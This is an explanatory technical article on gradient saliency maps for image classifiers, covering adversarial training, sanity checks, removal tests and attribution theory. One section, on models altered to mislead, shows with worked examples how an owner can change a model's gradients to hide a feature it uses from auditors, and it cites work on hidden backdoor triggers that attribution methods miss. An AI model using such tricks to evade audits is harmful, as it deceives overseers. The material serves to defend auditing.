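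The two robust Swin models had gradient maps that looked alike, with the same average L2 norm of 0.31, but their accuracy under attack differed by 4.5 percentage points. The difference appeared only away from the original photo, where the penalised model's gradient grew faster in the direction of an attack. Two models can therefore have similar gradient maps at every test image and still behave differently on nearby images.

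Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested the reverse by training a model to have image-like gradients. They rewarded the logit gradient for resembling the photo's edges, without penalising its size, and the model reached 35.02% accuracy under attack. When they applied the same reward to the gradient's absolute values, the model did not become robust. Its derivatives matched the edges in magnitude, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, so a map showing only magnitudes could make the model look robust.

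### Agreement between architectures trained alike

If training affects the size of the gradient more than architecture does, it may also affect the pattern more. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, tested this on three convolutional networks: PreActResNet-18, ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet. They trained each network in four ways on three datasets of small or medium-sized photos. The four ways were ordinary training with the Adam or SGD optimiser, and adversarial training with PGD or a faster, single-step attack. They then computed rank correlations between different models' maps for the same image, using six explanation methods, including the absolute logit gradient.

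Maps from adversarially trained models had little correlation with maps from ordinary ones. Maps from the two adversarial methods were more similar to each other than maps from the two ordinary methods were, and maps from the three architectures were strongly correlated when all were trained with PGD. Models trained alike therefore had similar maps across architectures mainly when the training was adversarial. Grad-CAM was an exception, because adversarial training did not consistently make its maps more similar across architectures.

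Some of the agreement may come from the photo. If the magnitudes of two gradients both follow the photo's edges, they will correlate even if the models use those edges differently. Correlating each map with a plain edge map would show how much agreement remains after accounting for edges.

In a second experiment on what the maps highlight, Santos and colleagues outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photos and divided the average map value inside the outline by the average outside. Models trained with PGD had a higher ratio than ordinarily trained models for every method except guided backpropagation. The researchers acknowledge that another group had reported, under quite different conditions, that adversarially trained models are more sensitive to backgrounds, so the question isn't settled. They did not test transformers.

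More recent evidence suggests that maps from different models don't generally agree. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* found only low to moderate average correlations between the Grad-CAM maps of different architectures trained for the same task, well below the consistency within one architecture. Agreement varied by image, from strong to almost none.

### Training for stable maps

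In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi asked whether adversarial training makes saliency maps more stable as well as cleaner. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. The saliency maps were gradients of the predicted class's logit, computed on 1,000 images per dataset that all three models classified correctly.

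Sparsity in the table is measured by the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same magnitude and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total magnitude. Output instability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits when the image changes slightly, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
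| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

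Adversarial training made the maps sparser, though hardly at all on Imagenette, the dataset with the largest images. It also made them change less when Gaussian noise was added to the image, and smoothing reduced the change further. But output instability increased on all three datasets, perhaps partly because the measure divides by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes that change smaller, so the ratio can rise even if the map is no less steady.

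Smoothing lowered output instability, but it stayed above the level of ordinary training in all three cases. On Imagenette, replacing the Gaussian blur with a mean or median filter brought it below that level, to 2.52 and 2.55. Smoothing also made the models much less accurate. The smoothed Imagenette model was wrong on a third of the test images, while the ordinary one was wrong on fewer than one in 25.

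### The density explanation

Nothing in the adversarial training objective asks for gradients that resemble images. One explanation comes from Srinivas and Fleuret, who proposed that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images in each class look like. Let f_i(x) be the logit of class i. One can define a probability density over images and classes together as

p(x, i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

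where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax probabilities, so the definition is consistent with the classifier's predictions. If the classes are equally likely, the logit gradient is also the gradient of log p(x | i), the direction in which the image becomes more typical of class i. If the implicit density is close to the real distribution of images, that direction should look like part of an image.

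They tested this on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 networks by making the implicit density better or worse. To improve it, they used score-matching, which minimises the average over the training images of

(sum of the second derivatives of f_i) + ½ · (squared length of the gradient of f_i)

The first term favours a logit that curves downward around each image and the second favours a small slope, so together they put real images near peaks of the density. Another network was trained to increase the first term instead, to make the density worse, and a fourth had only a penalty on the gradient's length. Images were then generated by raising a class's logit in each network step by step from a random start, and the networks were compared by how often a separate classifier recognised the class.

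| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Worsened density | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. They looked cleanest for the last two networks and noisiest for the one with the worsened density, as the hypothesis predicts.

But the experiment can't show whether the images became clearer because the model had a better density or because its function was smoother. The second term of the score-matching objective is a gradient penalty, and that penalty alone gave more recognisable images than the full objective. The ordinary network also assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit density was a poor model of photos. Srinivas and Fleuret left open why ordinary training should produce a good density.

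The hypothesis also concerns logit gradients, while most comparisons of robust models use loss gradients. Logit gradients can contain a component shared by all classes. Suppose a background pixel's brightness is independent of the other pixels and follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 in every class. At a brightness of 0.6, the derivative of its log-density is (0.5 − 0.6)/0.1² = −10 for every class. With a perfect density model, the pixel would therefore have a large logit gradient, though it has no bearing on the class. In the loss gradient, the shared −10 cancels, leaving a value of zero at that pixel.

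### The off-manifold explanation

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) start from the idea that realistic images form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. A small step along the surface gives another realistic image, while a step off it adds something like static. They propose that robust training mainly removes a model's sensitivity to steps off the surface, so the remaining gradient points along the surface and looks like part of an image.

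They prove that, for very small random changes, the share of the output's variation caused by off-surface steps equals the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length. If a gradient has a component of 3 along the surface and 4 off it, the off-surface share is 16/25, or 64%. Reducing the 4 to 1 lowers the share to 10%. The theorem is close to a restatement, so the account's substantive claim is that robust training shrinks the off-surface part first.

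A plausible reason is that a classifier needs to respond to some changes along the surface to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part of the gradient too far would raise the classification loss. Responding to static does not help classify the training images, so the penalty can remove the off-surface part without raising the classification loss.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and trained ResNet-18 models to be increasingly robust. As robustness increased, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With still more robustness, sensitivity along the surface and accuracy also fell.

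To measure how image-like each model's gradient was, they compared it with the output of a separately trained diffusion model, a kind of image generator that estimates how to make an image more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined, so the most robust model doesn't necessarily have the most image-like gradients. The result held for three ways of training robust models, including a gradient penalty, so it isn't specific to adversarial training.

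This account handles irrelevant content better than the density account does. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier are zero on parts of the image that are independent of the class. In a test, they added a letter A to pictures of digits and put noise on either the digit or the letter. The ordinary model was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained model. In datasets with many varied classes, however, backgrounds usually carry information about the class, so there may be no irrelevant part.

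The main gap, which Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge, is the lack of a proof that robust training of a deep network must work this way. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also limits how far the idea extends. It compared the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a model assigns to a class. The overlap was at chance for ordinary models and only slightly above it for the most robust ones. This shows that robust models still classify a vast range of inputs that look nothing like photos as members of a class. It doesn't contradict the 2023 measurements, which concern gradients at real images.

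### Why the maps are sparse

Neither account explains why adversarially trained models concentrate their gradients on so few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the kind of attack used in training. An attacker who can change every input value by up to ε can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised this same sum. Such a penalty favours a few large derivatives over many small ones. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) have almost the same length, but their sums are 1 and 1.4.

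Lunk and colleagues prove that, among equally accurate classifiers, a close relative of adversarial training selects one that balances a small average sum of absolute gradient entries against low complexity. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, as the amount of data and the number of neurons go to infinity and ε goes to zero. If the attack instead limits the Euclidean length of the change, the matching penalty is the gradient's Euclidean length, which does not favour sparse gradients in the same way. A sparse map may therefore partly reflect the attack used in training, rather than how few pixels matter for the task.

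### What a fair comparison fixes

Suppose two models have these loss gradients for the same three pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, loss gradient | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Model B, loss gradient | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Model A, scaled separately | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model B, scaled separately | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model A, shared scale | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model B, shared scale | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

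The two maps are identical when each is scaled separately. But if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction, model A's loss rises by 0.034 and model B's by 0.0034. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* warns that the scaled magnitudes in its side-by-side figure are likewise not comparable across models.

A shared scale would make the robust model's map almost black, given the fifty- to hundredfold differences in gradient size that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured. It is better to scale each map separately to show the pattern and print the gradient size beside it, as they did.

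Even a correctly measured tenfold difference in loss gradients may reflect only how confident the models are. If model A gives the class a probability of 0.90 and model B gives it 0.99, the factor 1 − p in the loss gradient is 0.10 for A and 0.01 for B, which accounts for the whole difference. Printing the probabilities shows this effect, and comparing gradients of the log-odds removes it.

The loss must also use the same class for each model. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (November 2026), which compares the input gradients of image classifiers and vision-language models, uses the correct label for images from a test set and each model's predicted class for other public images. Using predictions requires no labels, but when two models disagree, their maps explain different classes.

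Preprocessing can also change the size of the gradient. Some models divide each colour value by about 0.225 and others by 0.5. If two such models are equally sensitive to the original photo, the derivatives with respect to their normalised inputs still differ by a factor of about 2.2.

| Item | Rule for every model in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Photo | Same file, crop and resolution |
| Class | Same class, with each model's probability and prediction printed |
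| Target | Same output, such as the loss or the log-odds |
| Units | Derivatives with respect to the original pixel values |
| Drawing | Same colour rule, clipping and treatment of signs |
| Size | Same measure of gradient size, printed beside each map |
| Retrained copies | At least two per kind of training, since random seeds also change the maps |

Bhusal and colleagues used only photos that all the models classified correctly. This avoids comparing one model's mistake with another's success, but it also leaves out the harder photos, on which the models may differ most.

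### When a clearer map means a different model

A theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how a noisy map can be accurate. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each only slightly related to the label, with a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, but shifting each of them by 0.06 towards the wrong class makes it almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the shift.

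The first classifier's score has a derivative of 0.0001 with respect to every weak feature and zero with respect to the strong one, so its gradient map would look like an even haze. The second classifier's map has a single bright point. Both maps describe their classifiers exactly, and the second is clearer only because its classifier is simpler.

Real networks differ in a similar way. In 2019, Itazuri and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 models on photos with the textures replaced but the outlines kept. The adversarially trained model classified 11.08% of them correctly, compared with 6.90% for the ordinary model, although the ordinary model was about four percentage points more accurate on normal photos. When the colours were reversed, the adversarially trained model did worse, at 23.26% against 32.36%. These results are evidence, independent of gradient maps,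 that adversarial training changes which features a model uses.

People still respond to the clearer map. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from their three kinds of model to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated their trust in the model's classification on a five-point scale, averaging 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. On the datasets used, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two more trusted models were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinarily trained one. They were also much harder to mislead, though the students probably could not have seen this from a map.

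Robust models do better on some automatic tests and worse on others. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that stronger attacks during training mostly went with better scores on tests that remove or keep the highlighted pixels, with one exception. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) reports that robust models did better at locating objects and on a deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels and rewards a low remaining probability. They did worse on an insertion test, which adds the pixels back and rewards a high probability. A less confident model would show this split whatever its maps were like, because lower probabilities throughout improve the deletion score and worsen the insertion score.

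One result suggests that another model's map can be informative. Srinivas and Fleuret ranked pixels by the gradients of each of their four networks, then replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's average colour and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. Accuracy stayed higher with rankings from the score-matched and penalised networks than with rankings from the ordinary network's own gradients. The cleaner gradients may have been better at finding pixels that matter to any classifier, such as those on the object. They could not reveal a flaw peculiar to the ordinary network, such as reliance on a watermark that the other networks ignore. A clearer map from an adversarially trained model describes the deployed classifier only if that model is the one deployed.

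## Testing whether the map reflects what the model uses

It takes seconds to check whether a gradient map depends on what a classifier has learned. Testing whether the map highlights what the classifier relies on takes longer, because it requires altering images or training new networks. It makes sense to run the quick check first, since a method that fails it may not be worth testing further.

### Randomising the weights

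In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and drew the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map looks the same, it can't be showing what the trained network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back to the input. It also tested small convolutional and dense networks on pictures of digits and clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives at each ReLU, gave the same maps however many layers were randomised, and so did its product with Grad-CAM.

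In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. Such a network has only memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps again differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for its class.

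After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The outline comes from the photo, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the researchers used absolute values, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

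The following code runs the simplest version of the test on the ResNet-50 gradient computed earlier. It compares the ranking of the derivatives with and without their signs.

```python
def ranks(t):
    return t.flatten().argsort().argsort().float()

torch.manual_seed(0)
untrained = resnet50().eval()
g2 = torch.autograd.grad(untrained(x)[0, c], x)[0][0]

signed = torch.corrcoef(torch.stack([ranks(g), ranks(g2)]))[0, 1]
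size = torch.corrcoef(torch.stack([ranks(g.abs()), ranks(g2.abs())]))[0, 1]
```

The correlation of magnitudes can be above zero even for plain gradients, because an untrained network's gradient may follow the edges in a photo. Take a row of pixels with the values 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 and a network that computes ReLU(3 × pixel − 2 × next pixel) at each position and adds up the results. The ReLU is off only where 5 meets 9. The derivatives with respect to the four middle pixels are 1, −2, 3 and 1, so the edge stands out even though the network hasn't been trained to find edges. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a convolutional layer with arbitrary weights. They also show that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

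Passing the test is weak evidence that the map reflects what the model uses, because a program that generated random noise, using the network's weights as the seed, would also pass.

### Disputes about the randomisation test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images. Each image in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so trained and untrained networks could both produce a map of the digit without any fault in the method.

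Researchers designed tasks in which the right map would differ from an outline of everything in the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what was added. Both networks were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted the object the network was trained to identify, and the maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. The same happened when they put two photos side by side and only one determined the label.

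This evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. It doesn't apply to ordinary photo classifiers, for which the method's maps hardly changed when the weights did.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change, because this gives noisy maps an unfair advantage. Many of these tests use SSIM, a similarity index that depends on how two maps vary together. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is very low, which counts as a good result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success in these tests.

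Randomising only the upper layers also changes the network less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either. Strong activations also tend to stay important after randomisation. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues derive a formula that gives the weaker group at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a positive output. In a ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones, because skip connections carry much of the signal around that layer. An accurate explanation of such a network should therefore change only a little.

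Several of these researchers helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which often does badly on this test, but their argument about noise holds whatever method one prefers. They accept that explanations should depend on the weights. They advise using the test to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not for ranking the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much the noise matters. They averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing trained and randomised networks. Gradient methods then looked less sensitive to the weights, while the result for guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain a small part of it. For plain gradients,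 this averaging is the same as SmoothGrad, so this version of the test evaluates SmoothGrad rather than the plain gradient.

They also proposed a test that compares the entropy of two maps rather than their individual pixels. It sorts each map's values into bins, computes the entropy of the histogram, and reports the relative increase in entropy after randomising all the weights. If 90% of the values fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. An even split gives 0.69, an increase of 113%. No method was best on every network and dataset. The drawback is that a histogram doesn't record where the values are. If randomisation moved every bright pixel elsewhere in the image without changing the values, the score would be zero.

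### Randomisation on newer networks

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the test on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. After complete randomisation, some methods still produced maps that correlated with the originals. The highest rank correlation on ViT-B/16 was 0.454, for a version of LRP that the paper introduces. On VGG-16, another version of LRP had a correlation of 0.341. Methods other than guided backpropagation can therefore be insensitive to the weights, and this also happens outside convolutional networks.

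The paper also compares the calculations behind the maps. It describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels, and measures how far this distribution moves when the weights change. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no path in common. For both gradients and LRP, the distance jumped as soon as the first layer became random and quickly reached the level of a fully random network.

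The paths can change while the map stays the same. Suppose that in one network, a pixel affects the score only through hidden unit A, with weights of 2 and 3, and in another it acts only through unit B, with weights of 6 and 1. The derivative is 6 in both, although the networks share no path. The 2026 result therefore refines the criticism of methods like LRP, because their calculations do depend on the weights, but that information is lost when the results are added up per pixel. Someone who sees only the finished map still can't tell which paths the network used.

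### Planting a feature

For most photos, nobody knows which pixels a classifier uses. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset in which those pixels are known.

Each picture has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. Networks trained on these pictures reached 99.99% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel in the pattern block to zero, almost no predictions changed, which confirms that the networks relied on the digit.

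The logit gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary dense network nevertheless highlighted both blocks, so convolutions were not the cause. The gradients of adversarially trained versions of both networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the digit's changing position was responsible. They made a second dataset in which the digit was always on top, and on that dataset the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. They call the original problem feature leakage, because the map for one picture also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures.

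This can happen in a simplified dataset where each input has five positions, one holding +1 for class A or −1 for class B and the other four holding zero. A classifier that adds up the five values is always right, but its gradient is 1 at every position for every input, so the map doesn't show where the signal is. Similarly, Shah and colleagues prove that for very wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a best-separating classifier whose loss gradient is equally large in every block that can hold the signal and zero in the others.

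If an attacker can change each value by 0.35, lowering all five values of a class A input reduces the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, and the classifier gets it wrong. A safer classifier shrinks each value towards zero by 0.35 before adding, and treats anything smaller than that as zero. The same attack lowers its score only from 0.65 to 0.30. Its gradient at the original input is 1 at the signal and 0 at the four empty positions. This is one reason adversarial training could remove feature leakage. In an experiment with this kind of data and the same attack size, it did produce gradients concentrated on the signal.

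The leaking gradient is accurate for the classifier that adds the values, because writing −1 into an empty position would cancel the signal. But this example contradicts the common assumption that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction the model has just made.

Planted features can also be much harder to find than a digit in a block. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an ImageNet classifier to respond to hidden triggers, such as a small patch. They applied 16 attribution methods to images that contained the triggers. The methods often failed to pick out the triggers, and most did not reliably outperform an edge detector. Finding a trigger would be even harder for an auditor who had no images containing it.

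### Changing the highlighted pixels

If planting a feature isn't possible, one can change the pixels that the map marks as important and record how the prediction changes. The size of the change is hard to choose, because a gradient predicts the effect of small changes and most tests use large ones.

The saturated function from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), equals f(x) = min(x, 1). The table compares the change in output that its derivative predicts with the actual change, for changes in x of different sizes.

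| Starting point | Derivative | Change in x | Predicted change in f | Actual change in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| x = 0.9 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| x = 0.9 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

At x = 2, the gradient does not show that removing the feature would reduce the output to zero. At x = 0.9, it correctly predicts the effect of a small step but overestimates the effect of a large one fivefold.

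Removing features one at a time can also fail to show that the model uses them. The function min(x1 + x2, 1) equals 1 if either feature is present. When both are 1, both derivatives are zero and removing either feature changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. A classifier might respond this way to a dog's two ears when both are clearly visible in a photo.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, study this kind of redundancy with datasets built from logical rules such as AND and OR. The rule determines which inputs can matter, and they add other inputs that never do. Every saliency method they analysed missed some of the information needed for the class in at least some cases, and many gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero. They recommend removing the lowest-ranked inputs first. If a good map ranks both ears highly, accuracy should stay high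 through many removals, whereas removing the highest-ranked ear first might leave accuracy unchanged and make the map look bad.

Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photos, up to 30 squares per photo, with a blurred copy and recorded how quickly the class probability fell. They tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

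Both results can be true because guided backpropagation tends to mark edges, and edges matter to nearly any photo classifier. Its maps can therefore mark influential regions without depending much on the weights. Blurring also changes regions with many edges more than smooth ones, which may favour maps that follow edges. Like a map borrowed from another model, such a map could still fail to show a fault specific to the classifier.

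For transformers, *Playing the Network Backward* gives clearer results than the faithfulness tests in the benchmark of eight networks. It removed pixels from 565 photos in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's output. A smaller area means the output fell faster.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | First 5% of removals | First 20% of removals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.45 | 8.08 |
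| KernelSHAP | 8.29 | 7.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 8.10 | 7.02 |
| LRP-γ | 7.93 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 7.77 | 6.43 |

Plain gradients came last on both measures in the paper's main comparison, and also on a third removal score. A plain gradient map is therefore a poor guide to which pixels must be deleted to change this transformer's prediction. SmoothGrad, which only requires computing extra gradients, does noticeably better.

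Removal scores need a random map for comparison. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) included one in its tests on VGG-16. On a score called selectivity, where lower is better, the random map scored 3.57, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 4.84 and Grad-CAM++ at 5.96. On a different removal score, Integrated Gradients beat the random map. Holes scattered over the whole image may disturb a network more than the same number of holes in one place, because the result looks less like a photo. If so, a fall in probability is weak evidence that the map highlights the right pixels.

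### Removing pixels and retraining

When a network has been trained only on whole photos, its response to photos with many pixels removed is hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by removing pixels from the training images too and training a new network on the result. They found that plain gradients ranked pixels no better than chance.

Shah and colleagues extended the test with a measure called DiffROAR. They kept only the top k% of each image's pixels, ranked by gradient magnitude, and trained a new network. They trained another on the bottom k%. Then

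DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If accuracy is 60% with the top 20% of pixels and 70% with the bottom 20%, DiffROAR is −10 points, and the map's ranking puts less useful pixels above more useful ones. A random ranking gives zero on average.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), dense | Positive | Positive, and clearly higher |
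| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), dense | About the same as a random ranking at most levels | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative when k is below 40 | Positive |
| Ten groups of ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | Negative when k is below 40 | Positive |

Each value was the average of five runs. Stronger attacks during training generally gave higher scores. The results also held for loss gradients, so switching from the logit to the loss doesn't fix the ranking.

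A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest derivatives carried more usable information about the class than those with the largest. This doesn't show that the original network used the small-derivative pixels, because the retrained network is a different model and can learn from anything left in the image. Neighbouring pixels in a photo are also very similar, so a thin scattering of pixels over the whole object can be more useful than the same number packed together.

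Schwenke and Atzmueller describe another difficulty with retraining. The shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Deleting exactly the strokes of a handwritten 1 leaves a hole shaped like a 1, which a new network can learn to recognise. The removed pixels would then seem unimportant even if the map were perfect. BlockMNIST doesn't depend on retraining, and its results agree with the retraining results for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This makes it less likely that such side effects explain the whole difference between the two kinds of network.

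### Models altered to mislead

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the user. Someone who controls a model's weights can change its gradients while barely changing its predictions. Heo, Joo and Moon (*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, 2019) retrained image classifiers to give misleading explanation maps across a whole test set, with only a small loss of accuracy. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, 2020) merged a language model with a second network whose large gradients dominated those of the first.

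A classifier's input gradient can change without changing its predictions on the photos it receives. Suppose the corner pixel c is black, stored as 0, in every photo a classifier will receive. Adding 50·c to a logit changes no prediction on those photos, but it increases the derivative at the corner by 50. If the other derivatives are no larger than 3, scaling the map by its maximum makes everything except the corner nearly black. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of a photo doesn't remove this effect, because the added derivative is the same for every input.

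An owner can also hide a feature that the model does use. Suppose a loan model's score includes the term 3g, where g is 1 for applicants from a certain district and 0 for everyone else. The owner replaces this term with 9g² − 6g³, which is also 0 when g is 0 and 3 when g is 1, so every applicant gets the same score as before. The new term's derivative is 18g − 18g², which is zero at both values, so the gradient would wrongly indicate that the district has no effect.

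An auditor who changes g from 0 to 1 and runs the model again will find the full difference of 3. So if a gradient map supplied by the model's owner doesn't highlight a feature, that shouldn't count as evidence that the model ignores it. The auditor needs to be able to run the model on changed inputs, and should choose those inputs without telling the owner in advance. Randomising the weights wouldn't expose either trick, because the maps would change just as they do for a model built without these tricks.

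### What the impossibility theorems cover

The theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) concern methods that satisfy completeness and are linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A linear method explains the sum of two models by adding their explanations. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

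Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The result holds for families of models that are rich enough, which includes most neural networks.

An example with one feature shows where the problem comes from. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare the functions x and 4x − 3x². Both rise from 0 to 1, so a complete method must give the feature a value of 1 in both cases. But at the input their slopes are 1 and −2, so raising the feature slightly would raise the first output and lower the second, a difference the attribution doesn't show.

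Plain gradients are linear but not complete, so the theorems don't apply to them. The gradient also gives the correct answer to the question in the example, because it measures the slope.

The input gradient can miss the effect of large changes to the input. At x = 2, the function min(x, 1) and the constant function 1 both have value 1 and slope 0, so their gradients can't show that setting x to 0 would change the first output but not the second. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs, which works for large changes as well as small ones.

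A gradient remains an exact measure of how fast the output changes as one input value begins to change. This holds even for the manipulated loan model, whose score doesn't respond to a tiny change in g. But nobody can tell from the map how large a change can get before the gradient no longer predicts the output well. A user can find out by changing the input in steps of increasing size and comparing each result with the gradient's prediction. If the two already disagree for changes too small to see, the map is of little use for understanding how the classifier treats the objects in the photo.
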